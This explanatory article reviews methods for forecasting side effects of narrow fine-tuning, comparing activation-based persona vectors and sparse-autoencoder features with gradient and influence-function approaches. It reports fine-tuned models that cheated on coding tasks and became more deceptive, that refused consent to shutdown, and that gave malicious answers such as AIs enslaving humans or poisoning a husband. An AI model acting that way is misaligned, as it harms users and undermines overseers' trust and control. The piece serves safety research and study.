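# Forecasting the side effects of narrow fine-tuning: activation similarity and gradient similarity compared

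## What it means to forecast a side effect of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a comparatively small set of examples, usually to teach it one task, style or subject. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology reports. The examples cover only what the developer wants to change, but training adjusts weights, the numbers the model uses for everything it does, so its behaviour can also shift on matters the examples never mention. These shifts are side effects, which some papers call spillover. Forecasting a side effect means estimating, before training starts, which untargeted behaviours will change and in which direction. Researchers have proposed doing this by comparing either the model's internal activations or the weight updates that different data would cause.

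The problem became well known through a paper by Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues, posted in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole. Nothing in the examples marked the code as insecure, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The training was meant to make GPT-4o write insecure code, and it did so more than 80% of the time, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). But when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model for philosophical thoughts, it answered that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who was fed up with her husband.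 Betley and colleagues used the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data.

How common the bad answers are depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the original paper found misalignment in 20% of sampled answers over 8 selected questions and 6% over 48 pre-registered questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team picked the 8 afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The 6% figure is therefore the better guide to how far the misalignment spread. A second language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 on alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 on coherence.

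As an important control, Betley and colleagues built a second dataset with the same insecure code in the assistant's answers, but rewrote the user's messages to ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Models trained on this educational version showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recall the original team's explanation that one can account for the assistant's behaviour in the educational version without assuming malice.

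Later work found that the educational data can also produce misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% when they wrapped the same questions in text resembling the training prompts. GPT-4o barely showed this effect (0.3%). In Nadaf's runs on a much smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, the educational data produced, if anything, more misaligned answers than the insecure code (4.5 to 8.0%, compared with 1.8 to 5.2%). Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models, both above 200 billion parameters, showed it consistently across repeated runs. The side effect of a dataset therefore depends on the model and the test prompts, so a forecast has to specify both.

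### Activations, gradients and the statistics that score a forecast

A language model is a stack of layers whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. For every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads or writes, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations. Each layer takes a shared vector, the residual stream, as input and adds its output to it. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model in Nadaf's experiments, has 48 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide, so its state at one token and one layer is a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. A trait direction is a direction in that space that represents a trait such as malice or flattery. Researchers usually compute it by taking the mean activation over text that shows the trait and subtracting the mean over text that does not. Some papers call the result a persona vector.

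Training works on the weights. The loss measures how improbable the model finds the response it is supposed to give, and the gradient is the vector of slopes of that loss, one for each trainable weight. A plain training step moves the weights a little against the gradient:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ is the vector of weights, L the loss and η the step size. Most of the experiments in this field do not train every weight. They use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave each large weight matrix W frozen and learn a correction BA to it, where B is a tall thin matrix and A a short wide one. Schreiber and Goldstein used rank 32, matching the original study, which means that the thin side is 32 numbers across. For a square matrix of 5,120 by 5,120 such an adapter has about 328,000 numbers to learn instead of 26 million. The gradient that drives the training then covers the adapter alone.

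Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). The plain dot product also depends on the vectors' lengths, which can matter because a dataset with large gradients moves the weights further than one with small gradients.

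Two more statistics measure how well the forecasts match the results. Spearman correlation (ρ) measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 when one reverses the other to 1 when they match exactly. It depends only on order, so a forecast that overstates every change tenfold still has a ρ of 1 if it ranks the changes correctly. AUC applies when the outcome is yes or no. It is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

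### Forecasting, attribution and diagnosis

Papers on side effects address three different tasks, often with the same vectors, and success at one is easy to mistake for success at another.

| Task | Question | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Which behaviours will this training change? | The training data, the starting model, a list of behaviours to check |
| Attribution | Which training examples caused this known change? | The training data, the trained model, one chosen behaviour |
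| Diagnosis | What did training do to this model? | The trained model, usually with the starting model for comparison |

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) set up the full forecasting task in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They listed 24 traits, some prosocial, some antisocial and some concerned with the model itself, such as self-preservation. In the fine-tuning part of the study, they trained a model on 50 demonstrations of one trait and then measured how far each of the others had moved. The side effect of trait A on trait B is B's score after training on A minus B's score before, on a scale stretched at both ends so that changes near the floor or ceiling still register. A forecaster predicts this difference for every pair of different traits, and Hunter and colleagues grade all the predictions together by their Spearman correlation with the measured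 side effects.

The list of behaviours matters because an overall misalignment rate can miss changes in individual behaviours. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 8 open models on 13 datasets and scored the 104 resulting models on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models fine-tuned on the insecure-code dataset had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, but discrimination had risen by 18% of the maximum possible increase. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates on those questions, their scores typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, which is four times the measurement noise. Even a perfect forecast of the overall rate would therefore not show which behaviours had changed, and neither kind of measurement can be used to forecast a change in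 a behaviour that nobody put on the list.

A forecast can also be more specific than whether a trait will change. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations on the evaluation prompts alone, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Predicting which prompts will show the damage from a harmful fine-tune is a separate problem from predicting whether a given dataset is harmful.

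Unlike forecasting, attribution starts with a change that someone has already noticed. In *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), the inputs are the trained weights, the training set and a behaviour written as a differentiable function of the weights. The classical method is the influence function, which estimates how that behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. To test a ranking of the training examples, Kowal and colleagues remove the top-ranked ones, train again and see whether the behaviour weakens. Their datasets are half harmful and half benign by construction, so they can also compute an AUC. They note, however, that some harmful examples do more damage than others, which a yes-or-no label cannot capture.

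A method's success at attribution is weaker evidence that it can forecast side effects than it seems. In attribution, the investigator has already named the behaviour and the method only has to rank examples within one dataset, whereas a forecaster has one dataset and must rank the possible behaviours. The two tasks are easy to confuse because some scores can be used for both. For example, one method that Kowal and colleagues test compares training responses with the model's own responses along a trait direction, and this score can be computed on the starting model before any training.

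Diagnosing a fine-tuned model doesn't require any training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same unrelated web text and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The average difference over the first five tokens was enough to identify the subject of the training. A language-model agent with access to this information identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. The method is useful to an auditor who receives a model of unknown history, but it can't help a developer decide whether to train, because it needs the fine-tuned model. It also mainly recovers the subject of the training, which the developer already knows.

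### Why reading the data is not enough

The simplest way to forecast side effects would be to have a person or another language model read the training examples and judge what effects training on them will have. The two code datasets show why this is difficult. They differ only in what the user asks for. The assistant's answers are identical, so any score computed from those answers alone must give both datasets the same forecast.

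Intuition about framing is generally a poor guide to side effects, although in this case a careful reader who already knows the result could look at the requests as well and notice the missing excuse. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added a line to every insecure-code example telling the model that it is "a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model still wrote insecure code, but with the line removed at test time it gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions than a model trained without the line. A reader could easily have expected the opposite. Tan and colleagues also got emergent misalignment from harmless examples in which the assistant professes unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Examples with popular tastes in the same format had no such effect.

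Reading the training examples does give some information about side effects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used a rubric to grade how wrong and how assertive each piece of bad advice was. The grades correlated somewhat with a gradient-based estimate of each example's influence on misalignment. But filtering the data by estimated influence before retraining worked better than filtering by the rubric. The most influential examples also differed between models, which a fixed grade for the text cannot reflect.

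A measurement inside the model can in principle distinguish the two code datasets, because the model's activations at each code token and the loss on that token both depend on the preceding request.

Activation similarity uses the first of these. A researcher chooses a behaviour from the list, builds a trait direction for it from the starting model, then runs the training examples through the same model and measures how far their activations lie along that direction. The common version subtracts the position of the model's own responses to the same prompts, which gives the projection difference. The further the training data lie towards the trait, the larger the increase the method forecasts. The method uses only forward passes through the model and needs a separate direction for each behaviour.

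Gradient similarity compares two gradients of the loss at the starting weights, one computed on the fine-tuning data and the other on sample responses that show the behaviour, by taking their dot product or cosine. If the two point the same way, a small step of training on the data also makes the sample responses more probable, so the researcher forecasts that the behaviour will increase. The forecast is a decrease if the gradients are opposed and little change if they are at right angles. The method requires sample responses for each behaviour and a backward pass through the model for each gradient. Its reasoning holds strictly only for a very small step, whereas a real fine-tune takes many steps.

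## The case for activation similarity

Researchers who forecast side effects from activations start from the idea that a language model represents traits before anyone fine-tunes it. Many kinds of people wrote its original training text, and representing what kind of person is writing makes the next word easier to predict. Malice, flattery and carelessness would then each correspond to a direction in activation space. When someone fine-tunes the model on bad medical advice, a shift towards malice makes that advice more probable and so lowers the loss. The same shift also changes the model's answers about money, politics and marriage. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on" and then how that person would act in other situations.

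This account can yield a forecast only if training moves the model along a direction when the training data lies further along it than the model's own answers do, and if that movement changes the behaviour.

### From a trait to a number

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, turned the idea into an automated procedure that needs only a trait and a plain-language description of it. A language model writes prompts that bring out opposite behaviours, such as evil and non-evil answers, and the model under study responds to them. The researchers then average the residual-stream activations at one layer over the tokens of each response x, which gives a single vector h(x). The trait direction v is the mean of h(x) over responses with the trait minus the mean over responses without it. The subtraction cancels most of what the two sets share, such as the format of an assistant's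 answer. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the same kind of extraction to 53 traits, with 40 prompts for each.

Steering experiments show that a direction can cause a trait. In steering, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it is writing. When Chen and colleagues steered with the evil vector, the model began to talk about unethical acts. The sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent facts. Nadaf found less misalignment after projecting a persona subspace out of the activations, which suggests that fine-tuning uses such directions too.

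The projection difference applies the direction to a training set. Let y be the response in the training data to prompt x, y′ the response that the untrained model writes itself, and a(x, y) the average activation over a response. With v scaled to length 1, the score of a dataset with n examples is

projection difference = (1/n) Σ v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Suppose activations had only two dimensions and the evil direction was (0.6, 0.8). If the training responses lie on average at (2, 1), their projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If the model's own responses lie on average at (1, 0.5), their projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. The projection difference is 1.0, so the forecast is that training will make the model more evil. Now suppose the training responses lay at (1.8, −0.1) instead. They would be one unit away from the model's own responses, but the difference, (0.8, −0.6), is at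 right angles to the evil direction, so the projection difference is 0. Training on this data would still change the model in some way, but according to this measure it would not make the model more evil.

Generating the model's own responses takes time. Kowal and colleagues, whose Concept Influence method combines trait directions with gradients, also describe a faster score that omits these responses. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the projection difference and 1,161 for influence functions. But a response can score high simply because the model already writes that way. In the two-dimensional example, the model's own answers would score 1.0, even though training on them would change little.

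A projection difference is a distance in activation space, not a direct measure of behaviour. To convert a difference of 1.0 into a predicted trait score, a researcher must fit a line to the results of earlier fine-tunes. Without those results, the measure can still rank several datasets by how much of one trait they will produce. But a forecast of side effects requires ranking several traits for one dataset. That means also assuming that a unit along the evil direction changes behaviour about as much as a unit along the sycophancy direction.

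### Results for evil, sycophancy and hallucination

Chen and colleagues tested their vectors on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of their training sets contained explicit examples of evil, sycophancy or hallucination. Others contained only narrow mistakes, such as wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Training on these mistakes also made the models more evil, sycophantic and prone to invent facts. A language-model judge scored each trait from 0 to 100.

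They first measured how far fine-tuning had moved the model's average activation along each trait's vector. This shift correlated with the trait's score at between 0.76 and 0.97 (Pearson's r, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line). The shift along one trait's vector also correlated with the scores for other traits, at between 0.34 and 0.86. The vectors therefore carry information about their own traits, but the bad traits also tend to rise together. Part of the high correlation may simply reflect the difference between harmful and harmless datasets.

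Unlike this shift, the projection difference can be calculated before training, and Chen and colleagues report that it also predicted which datasets would produce which traits. They then tested it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million real conversations between people and chatbots. For each trait, they trained one model on the conversations with the highest projection difference, one on those with the lowest, and one on a random sample. Models trained on the high-difference conversations showed more of the trait than those trained on the random sample, and models trained on the low-difference conversations usually showed less. The pattern held after another language model removed every conversation that openly displayed the trait.

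This is better evidence than a correlation across purpose-built datasets, because the researchers used the score to choose the data and then checked what training did. It also suggests that the score can detect things a reader would miss, since the filter had already removed what a reader would notice. However, the chosen conversations had the highest and lowest scores in a very large pool. A developer's single ordinary dataset will usually score nearer the middle, where side effects are harder to forecast.

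A more basic objection is that the user must name the trait in advance, as with any list of behaviours. Automation reduces the problem, because each extra trait needs only a description and some computation, and a list of 53 traits is practical. The overlap between bad traits also helps a little, since a vector for evil would give some warning about a dataset that mainly causes hallucination. But neither helps with a harmful change unlike anything on the list, so some researchers have tried to get the directions from the model itself.

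### The toxic persona feature

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of components. It takes an activation vector z, converts it into a much longer vector h in which almost every entry is zero, and reconstructs z from the few that remain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, give a common version:

h = TopK(W_e z − b)
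ẑ = W_d h + b

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero, and training minimises the squared distance between ẑ and z. Each entry of h, called a feature or latent, has its own direction in activation space, given by a column of W_d. Because only a few features can be active at once, many of them come to correspond to a recognisable concept. Researchers label a feature after training, by looking at the texts that activate it most, so they don't need to specify the concepts beforehand.

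Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, applied the technique to GPT-4o at OpenAI. They fine-tuned the model on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and on insecure code. They then ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning. From the 2.1 million features in their autoencoder, they selected the 1,000 whose activation had risen most on average across nine misaligned models. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and kept the 10 that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

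The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues named the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding its direction made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. The ten features affect behaviour differently. Steering with the toxic persona produced more recommendations to break the law but not more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors.

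The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models (an AUC of 1) in the fields that Wang and colleagues examined. They had picked the feature partly for its rise in misaligned models from this same collection, so the result is somewhat weaker evidence than a perfect score suggests. A more demanding test used mixtures of good and bad data. With 6,000 examples in total, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already clearly more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment questions, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

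These measurements are taken on models that have already been fine-tuned, so they are diagnosis, not forecasting, in the terms used earlier. They could still let a developer avoid a bad outcome, for example by revealing a problem after a short trial run. They also partly address the objection about naming traits. When Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data alone, without any misalignment questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone reading the labels might have spotted them. But the team did not know whether a search without test questions could also establish which features cause harm, and in their experiment they already knew what kind of harm to expect.

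With millions of directions available, some will separate any two groups of models by chance, so trait directions need to be tested against others. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compares seven trait directions with seven directions for harmless concepts, such as formality, humour and warmth, and with seven random ones. A classifier that tracked the trait directions during training missed 1.8% of dangerous cases, compared with 36.9% for the harmless concepts and 43.9% for the random directions. But distance along the trait directions was not a reliable sign of misalignment on its own. In a matched comparison on advice about extreme sports, harmless data also moved some models far along these directions without making them misaligned.

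### Narrow training leaves unusually strong traces

Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy because the fine-tuning was brief, the data covered one narrow subject and the resulting misbehaviour was obvious. The misaligned representation was therefore likely to be among the largest changes in the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* suggests that much of the field studies similarly easy cases. Its 33 test models included ones trained on false facts, risky financial advice and a word-guessing game. An agent given the activation differences and five questions to the models identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, while the best chat-only agent, given fifty questions, did so in 39%.

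The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example concerns cake baking, the model can lower its loss by representing cake baking all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the trace with the original model's. This raised the loss on the training data and, in two of three models, lowered the loss on ordinary web text, as expected from overfitting. Adding one web document for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably name the aim of the fine-tuning. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. However, one model also learned the intended false facts less well when web text was added, which explains part of the weakening of its trace.

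This is a serious problem for measurements taken after training, such as the shift along a persona vector or the rise in the toxic persona feature. Both have their best results on models with this kind of narrow training, so a developer who fine-tunes on varied data should expect a weaker signal. The early rise at 5% bad data is somewhat reassuring, but the other 95% came from the same narrow field, so the dataset was still far from varied.

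The projection difference doesn't depend on the trained model's activations, so it avoids this form of the problem, but it has a related weakness because it averages over the dataset. If a tenth of a dataset scores 1.0 and the rest matches the model's own answers, the average is 0.1, and a line fitted to pure datasets would forecast a tenth of the effect. Behaviour may not follow that line. In OpenAI's mixtures, misalignment stayed at zero for small shares of bad data and appeared only at larger ones. Scoring examples one at a time avoids the averaging, and the LMSYS experiment shows that this can work on varied, real conversations. That experiment is therefore the most important evidence against the concern about artificial test models, although its training sets contained only the most extreme examples.

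### Data that moves a feature but not the behaviour

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether data moves the model along a direction and whether the behaviour then follows. They first repeated the search for persona features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a copy trained on good advice in the same field. The models trained on harmful advice had misalignment rates of 17% to 35%.

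About 30 features per model looked relevant from their labels, and roughly a fifth of these caused misalignment when the researchers steered with them. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature for requests to play a harmful, unrestricted assistant produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from the same pool of strongly shifted features had almost no effect, which supports the idea that meaningful persona directions control the behaviour. But among the features that looked relevant, how far a feature had shifted during fine-tuning did not correlate with how much misalignment it caused under steering, so a large shift is not enough to show that a feature matters.

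Vetter and colleagues then ranked one million web documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 harmful features. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of coercion and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning a model on the top 1,000 documents for a feature made that feature more active in 21 of the 23 cases.

The researchers selected further documents for three of the features and edited them into pairs of a user's request and an assistant's reply, keeping the human author's content and tone. Training on these pairs produced little misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6% of answers, in a run where 32% of answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new request-and-reply pairs based on the same documents, misalignment reached about 10%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. The documents' subject matter also contributed, since pairs based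 on random documents produced less misalignment in Gemma 3 27B under the same training settings (4.0% compared with 10.4%).

One interpretation from Vetter and colleagues is that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the role of assistant. A story about a villain activates the persona without presenting the assistant as the villain. If that is right, a forecast based only on how strongly data activates a trait direction will give false alarms for fiction, history and journalism. The projection difference might do better because it compares two answers to the same request, but this experiment ranked documents by activation alone, so it does not test that possibility.

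### Injecting a dataset into the untrained model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a forecast that needs no trait direction at all. They call the task Data2Behavior. Their method runs each training example through the untrained model, records the activation at its last token, and averages these over the dataset to get one vector per layer, h_f. It then adds a multiple of that vector to the model's activations while the model answers test questions:

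ã = a + α h_f

The model's answers under this treatment are the forecast of how it will answer after fine-tuning. The user still has to choose the questions, so the objection about naming behaviours in advance applies here too. However, the user does not have to construct contrasting examples of each trait.

The main test used data that gives a model an unexplained preference, for instance for pandas or for Ronald Reagan. People and language models had screened the data to remove anything related to the preference, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found a sign of it. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the share of answers that name the target:

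| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. The forecast for Reagan has the right direction but is much too small, and the one for New York has the wrong direction. Yet the four forecast changes rank in the same order as the four real ones, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1. With so few cases this could be luck, and a rank correlation doesn't measure whether each forecast has the right size or direction.

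For New York, fine-tuning on ordinary data without the hidden preference lowered the share to 0.8%, so most of the collapse was drift, meaning change that fine-tuning produces regardless of which trait the data targets. The dataset's average activation did not predict this drift. On a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the method forecast 23.2% for pandas (actual 63.4%) and 38.6% for New York (actual 17.4%).

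In a separate test of safety, the method correctly forecast that fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on harmless instructions would make it less safe. After training on data unrelated to safety, the model's share of unsafe answers to attack prompts rose from 40.75% to 44.85%, whereas the forecast was 52.10%. The error comes partly from the injection strength, α. The researchers tried several strengths and reported the best result. At strength 1 the forecast would have been 46.90%, much closer to the measured share, and at strength 3 the model's output broke down. A developer who has not yet trained the model has no measured result to use in choosing α. Until there is a rule for setting α in advance, the method is more useful for flagging suspicious datasets than for estimating the size of an effect.

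Measuring activation similarity for the panda data on Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. But Wang, Xu and colleagues note that every example in their training sets carried the hidden preference, and that a mixture of normal and biased examples would be harder.

### Predicting which questions and subjects will change

Fine-tuning on a single dataset can make a model's answer to one question much worse while barely changing its answer to another. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* predicts these differences from prompt activations. The researchers used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and two datasets, one of risky financial advice and one of insecure code. They projected each question's activations before fine-tuning onto 150 random directions. They then used linear regression to relate these 150 numbers to how harmless the fine-tuned model's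 answers to that question were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

On questions held out from the fit, the regression explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in harmlessness. In the best case, its typical error was 16.4 points, compared with 24.1 for predicting the average score for every question. So the model's state when it reads a question contains information about how vulnerable the answer is. But the regression has to be fitted to scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned, and it doesn't use the fine-tuning data. A developer could use it to test a few hundred questions and estimate the results for thousands more.

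Another analysis in the same work does use the training data. The researchers measured how much of a test question's activation lay within the main directions of variation among the training prompts' activations. The greater this overlap was before fine-tuning, the more closely the later shift in the question's activation matched the direction of the shifts for the training prompts. At the middle layer, with activations from the last token, a fitted curve explained 84% of the variation, compared with 3% when random directions replaced those of the training prompts. At the final layer, it explained 26%. Like the feature shifts in the web documents, these activation shifts don't show how the model will behave.

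Zhang and colleagues forecast changes in ability, such as whether mathematics training will damage a model's knowledge of engineering. They first have to guess which autoencoder features the training will change. For this they use in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They put two worked solutions from the training set in the prompt and note the 100 features that change most. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 57 of these were also among the 100 that changed most in actual fine-tuning. The transfer score of a subject is the total squared change in those features when the prompt contains five worked examples from that subject:

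score = average over questions of Σ_j [h_j(with examples) − h_j(without)]²

where j runs over the 100 features. A high score means that the subject relies on the features that training is likely to disturb.

They fine-tuned three models on 817 mathematics problems and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects. The correlation between the score and the size of the change in accuracy was above 0.75 in all three models. With training sets for programming and health, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.71. Predicting the changes directly from the activations, without first identifying the features that training would alter, gave no meaningful correlation.

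Two choices make these figures look better than a developer could expect. First, the score forecasts the size of a change but not whether it is a gain or a loss. Zhang and colleagues defend this because accuracy fell in nearly every subject, by 9.8% in engineering but only 0.2% in law for the Qwen model. Their reasoning holds for this training set, but a forecast of side effects generally needs the direction. Second, they computed the main correlations on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, leaving out those in the middle, which are the hardest to rank.

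The method also depends on guessing the altered features correctly. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them, their guesses overlapped much less with the features that actually changed, and the correlation was low. The correlation became strong again when they used the features that had changed, but a developer can find those only by training the model.

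## The case for gradient similarity

The case for gradient similarity starts from the fact that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour only by changing its weights. Two texts can produce similar activations and still have different effects as training data, as Vetter and colleagues found when they trained models on stories about villains. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, therefore look for a measure of what training on an example would do to the model, whatever the text looks like. The gradient is a natural candidate. Insecure code and advice to poison a husband have no subject in common, but if training on each would change the weights in similar ways, training on the first will also make the second more probable.

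### How a step on one dataset changes the loss on another

Let A be the fine-tuning data and B a set of sample responses that show some behaviour, such as malicious answers to ordinary questions. If a training step on A is small, the loss on B changes by about its slope times the movement of the weights:

L_B(θ_new) − L_B(θ) ≈ ∇L_B(θ) · (θ_new − θ)

As before, a plain training step moves the weights by −η ∇L_A(θ), where η is the step size, also called the learning rate. Substituting this movement gives

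L_B(θ_new) − L_B(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_A(θ) · ∇L_B(θ)

So the loss on B falls by about the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the gradient on A is (3, 4) and the gradient on B is (4, 3). Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step on A lowers the loss on B by about 0.24. If that loss is the negative log-probability of a whole response, the response becomes about 1.27 times as probable (e^0.24), even though the model never trained on it. If the gradient on B were (−4, −3) instead, the dot product would be −24, and the same step would raise the loss on B by about 0.24, making the response less probable. If it were (4, −3), at right angles to the gradient on A, the dot product would be 0 and the forecast would be no change in the loss on B.

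The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the learning rate. If the loss on B curves upwards with a second derivative of 10 in every direction, the omitted term in this example is 0.0125, which is small next to the forecast fall of 0.24. At a learning rate of 0.1, the forecast fall is 2.4 but the omitted term is 1.25, so the real fall is about half the forecast. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but many fine-tunes use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. An exact version would replace the gradient on A with the rescaled step.

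### From one step to a whole training run

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, extended this result to a full training run. Their method, TracIn, adds up the first-order changes over all the steps in which training used a particular example. Doing this exactly would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses a few saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints:

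score(a, b) = Σ_i η_i ∇L_a(θ_i) · ∇L_b(θ_i)

where a is a training example, b is the example whose loss is of interest and θ_i are the weights at checkpoint i.

In a network with 240,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits, the first-order estimate for each step correlated at 0.978 with the real change in loss. The approximation therefore works well for single steps, at least in a network this small. Using only a few checkpoints is a rougher approximation that may make the estimates less accurate (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Different checkpoints can also identify different examples. In an image classifier trained on partly mislabelled data, Garima and colleagues found more mislabelled deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more trucks with the 150th, probably because the model learned these classes at different times.

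Garima and colleagues note that TracIn's formula can also score an example that was never in the training data, to estimate what would have happened if training had used it. A developer who has not yet fine-tuned the model has only one checkpoint, the starting model, so the gradient forecast is a version of TracIn with a single term in its sum over checkpoints. It misses whatever the gradients would show only later in training.

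### Correcting for curvature

The influence function, mentioned earlier as the classical method of attribution, comes from statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. For a behaviour f and a training example z, the influence is

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_z(θ)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the whole training set. Apart from H⁻¹, this is the same dot product as before. The minus sign means that if f is the loss on B, a negative influence is a fall in that loss.

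The matrix H measures how steeply the loss on the rest of the training data curves as the weights change. Where the curve is steep, even a small change would damage the model's performance on other examples, so a new example has little effect in that direction. Suppose the curvature in the earlier example is 1 along the first weight and 4 along the second. The correction divides each contribution by its curvature, so the two contributions of 12 become 12 and 3, and the total falls from 24 to 15. The correction can also change a forecast of no effect into a forecast of some effect. The gradients (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a dot product of 12 − 12 = 0, but after the correction the total is 12 − 3 = 9.

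Koh and Liang show why the curvature correction can matter with a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. With the correction, many training images of 7s make a particular test 7 harder to recognise, because the model treats them as very different from it. Without the correction, the measure is the plain dot product of the gradients, and every training 7 appears to help. Comparing the images by resemblance also fails to reveal the harmful ones.

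The correction is hard to compute for a language model. Even the single adapter described earlier, with about 328,000 numbers, has a curvature matrix with more than 100 billion entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and replaces its large matrix with a product of two much smaller ones, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the gradients at its outputs. This let them compute influences in models with up to 52 billion parameters.

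An example in "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" supports the idea that influence can reflect more than shared wording. The paper looked for the training texts that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the refusal but were about subjects like church history. In the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. However, influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases in a training text came in the opposite order, so it still depended partly on form.

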